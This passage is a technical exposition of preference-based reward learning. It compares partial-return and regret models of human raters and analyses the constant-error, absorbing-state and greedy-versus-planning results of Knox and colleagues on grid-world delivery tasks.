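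The experiments also suggest that engineers may not be able to choose the most convenient model and train raters to follow it. Regret labels were more useful for learning in the delivery task, but raters' skill at giving them didn't carry over to a new task. Teaching raters to use partial return was easier but didn't improve the learned reward.

### What a rater has to know

The main argument against the regret model is still that it assumes raters know what optimal behaviour would achieve. In the delivery task, raters can roughly estimate this by glancing at the map, because a van closer to its destination is usually better off. Someone comparing two unfinished proofs or two halves of a chess game has no such shortcut. The regret model's success on the grid may therefore show only that people consider a clip's likely consequences, not that they know the optimal values.

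Knox and colleagues' data partly support the assumption, because regret predicted the answers better even though the best route was hard to find. But the answers would probably have looked much the same if people had used distance to the destination as a substitute for value.

The regret model also assumes that people ignore luck. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues separate this assumption from the rest by defining the change in expected return:

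partial return + V*(last state) − V*(first state).

In a deterministic task, the change in expected return equals the negated regret, so the delivery data support both equally. The two differ when outcomes are random. In the earlier choice between a safe option worth 0 and an even gamble for 11 or −10, winning and losing have the same regret, but the change in expected return is 10.5 for a win, −10.5 for a loss and −0.5 for the safe option. Someone who judges by this change prefers a winning gamble to the safe option and the safe option to a losing gamble. Like partial return, the change is higher after good luck, but it also counts what comes after the clip.

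Henrik Marklund and Benjamin Van Roy proposed a related model in 2024, which scores a clip by its "bootstrapped return", its partial return plus an estimate of future return. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues explain that this avoids two assumptions made when using the change in expected return: that behaviour after the clip is optimal and that the rater knows how the environment works. The estimate can reflect the rater's beliefs, even mistaken ones.

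This matters when the person's beliefs are wrong. In the two-step example, suppose a person thinks s1 is worth only 0.5, when optimal play there earns 2. At s0, L then scores 0 + 0.5 and R scores 1, so the person prefers L only 38% of the time. A learner that assumes regret concludes that R is the better action. A learner given the person's belief can subtract 0.5 from the log-odds of −0.5 and recover the true difference in reward, −1. But that belief has to be learned some other way, because single-step comparisons alone reveal only the sum of the reward and the future reward the person expects, much as demonstrations do.

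*SP3O* requires less of raters in a different way, since they need to understand only how the environment responds to the current policy. A person could learn this by watching the agent, without knowing how to solve the task. But what people learn about one policy may not apply to the next, so old labels may become misleading as the agent improves.

### When the learner mistakes advantage for reward

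Most systems that learn from human comparisons assume that people judge by partial return. Knox and colleagues (2023) ask what happens if people judge by regret instead. The usual algorithm gives every state–action pair a score g(s,a), adds up the scores in each segment and adjusts them until the logistic formula fits the labels. The same calculation makes g approximate the reward if people judge by partial return, and the optimal advantage if they judge by regret. In the regret case, an engineer who assumes partial return will run reinforcement learning with the advantage as the reward.

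This mistake does not harm the final policy if the learner has the exact advantage. An agent that treats hard advantages as rewards can never collect more than 0, and it collects exactly 0 by always taking a best action. So every state has a value of 0 whatever the discount factor, and each action's Q-value equals its immediate reward, so the optimal policies are the same as under the true reward.

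The advantage can be easier to learn from than the true reward because it penalizes each mistake immediately. Knox and colleagues tested this on 100 grids with Q-learning, a standard algorithm that improves its estimates by trial and error. It learned fastest with the exact advantage as the reward, more slowly with an advantage estimated from 100,000 noiseless preferences, and slowest with the true reward. But an agent that knows the advantage doesn't need this training, because it can take the action with the highest advantage in each state. Knox and colleagues report in the 2024 version of the paper that this greedy policy, based on the estimated advantage, beat all three versions of Q-learning.

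### Why the length of an episode matters

An especially harmful error in a learned advantage is a constant c added to every score, which comparisons between segments of equal length can't reveal. The constant doesn't change the greedy policy, because every action in a state gains the same amount. But an agent that treats the scores as rewards collects c on every move, which gives it an incentive to prolong the episode if c is positive and to end it sooner if c is negative.

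The delivery task shows how large the error must be to keep the van from delivering. On ordinary road, a loop of n moves has a reward of −n and returns the van to the same place, so its total regret is n. With the error, the learned reward for the loop is n(c − 1). If c is above 1, every lap adds reward, and an agent that doesn't discount the future will circle forever and never deliver anything. If two neighbouring cells contain coins, the van can drive back and forth between them for a true reward of zero, so any positive error is enough.

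A negative error gives the agent an incentive to finish quickly. For a van that is ten moves from its destination and next to a sheep, hitting the sheep has a regret of 41 + 50 = 91. With an error of c per move, driving to the destination earns 10c and hitting the sheep earns c − 91, so the agent hits the sheep if c is below about −10. In this example, a negative error must be about ten times as large as a positive one to ruin the policy.

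Knox and colleagues remove this freedom by continuing each episode after it ends. The van enters an absorbing state, which it never leaves and where every step has a reward of 0, and some training segments include these steps. Suppose one segment shows the last move to the destination followed by two steps in the absorbing state, and another shows three optimal moves elsewhere. Both have zero regret, so people choose each half the time. If the learner scores every ordinary move too high by c, it gives the first segment c and the second 3c, which are equal only if c is zero. These comparisons also help when people judge by partial return, because the learner can infer from them how the reward for an ordinary move compares with 0.

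The repair relies on people thinking that nothing of value happens after the end. Knox and colleagues point out that this may be false. If a van that finishes early can start another delivery, a rater may give it credit for the time saved, and the learned reward will then be wrong by a different constant.

### What the grid-world experiments measured

In the 2023 experiments, a program generated the labels from exact regret, so the results measure how much harm the learner's mistake does, not how people judge. In 30 random grids, the researchers learned a separate score for every state and action from segments of three moves. They then compared an agent that took the highest-scoring action in each state with one that treated the scores as rewards and planned ahead.

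Without steps from the absorbing state, the agent that planned ahead performed poorly. Including them helped it greatly and made no noticeable difference to the greedy agent. They also moved the highest score in each state closer to 0, where it should be, though not all the way. (The caption of the results figure attributes the improvement to the greedy agent, but this contradicts the text and looks like a swapped label.)

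Knox and colleagues then tried to predict which agent would do better. The agent that plans ahead never ends the episode if any available loop has a positive learned reward, and always ends it if every loop has a negative one. Planning ahead should therefore do worse when this tendency conflicts with the true optimum, and it can do better when the two agree. They ran 1,080 tests on 90 small grids, with 10, 100 or 1,000 preferences. The two agents performed equally well in all but 75 tests, and the researchers report that 73 of those fitted their hypothesis. Their table of predictions pairs the cases the opposite way, which may be another labelling slip.

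Knox and colleagues suggest that these results may explain why algorithms that assume partial return work so well even though partial return describes human judgement poorly. The grid experiments support this only in part, because each grid was small enough for the learner to store a separate score for every action, whereas neural networks make errors that differ from state to state. They also warn that an unintended tendency to seek or avoid the end of an episode often remains even with the absorbing state.

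### The opposite mistake

A learner that assumes regret when people judge by partial return can fail even with perfect data. Suppose unlimited comparisons of single steps reveal the scores in the two-step example up to a constant c. The table shows which plan each agent chooses.

| People judge by | Learned scores for L, R at s0 and L, R at s1 | Greedy agent | Agent that plans ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
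| Partial return | c, 1 + c, 2 + c, c | R | L twice, if c > −1 |
| Regret | c, −1 + c, c, −2 + c | L twice | L twice, if c > −1 |

The correct plan is to play L twice. An agent that plans ahead finds it with either kind of label, provided the constant isn't too low. The greedy agent needs regret labels, because it uses only the immediate score, and partial return doesn't include the reward that L makes available later. For the same reason, CPL goes wrong on partial-return comparisons of single steps.

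For this reason, Knox and colleagues advise against another way to repair the learned advantage, subtracting a number in each state so that the highest score there becomes 0. This works with regret labels, and on 90 small grids it removed every difference between the two agents. With partial-return labels, it would change the true rewards in the example to −1 for L and 0 for R at s0, and to 0 for L and −2 for R at s1. Playing L twice would then earn −1 and playing R would earn 0, so even an agent that plans ahead would wrongly choose R.

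The 2022 paper by Knox and colleagues includes a related experiment on 100 random grids, in which both learners estimated a reward and then planned with it. Each learner did best with labels from its own preference model, and the regret learner with regret labels did best of all. When each learner was given the other model's labels, the partial-return learner did better than the regret learner. An engineer who doesn't know how people judge therefore has a reason to learn a score under partial return and plan ahead with it, provided the data include steps after the end of an episode. If the raters do judge by regret, the engineer will have added an unnecessary training step and, when labels are scarce, will get a somewhat worse policy.
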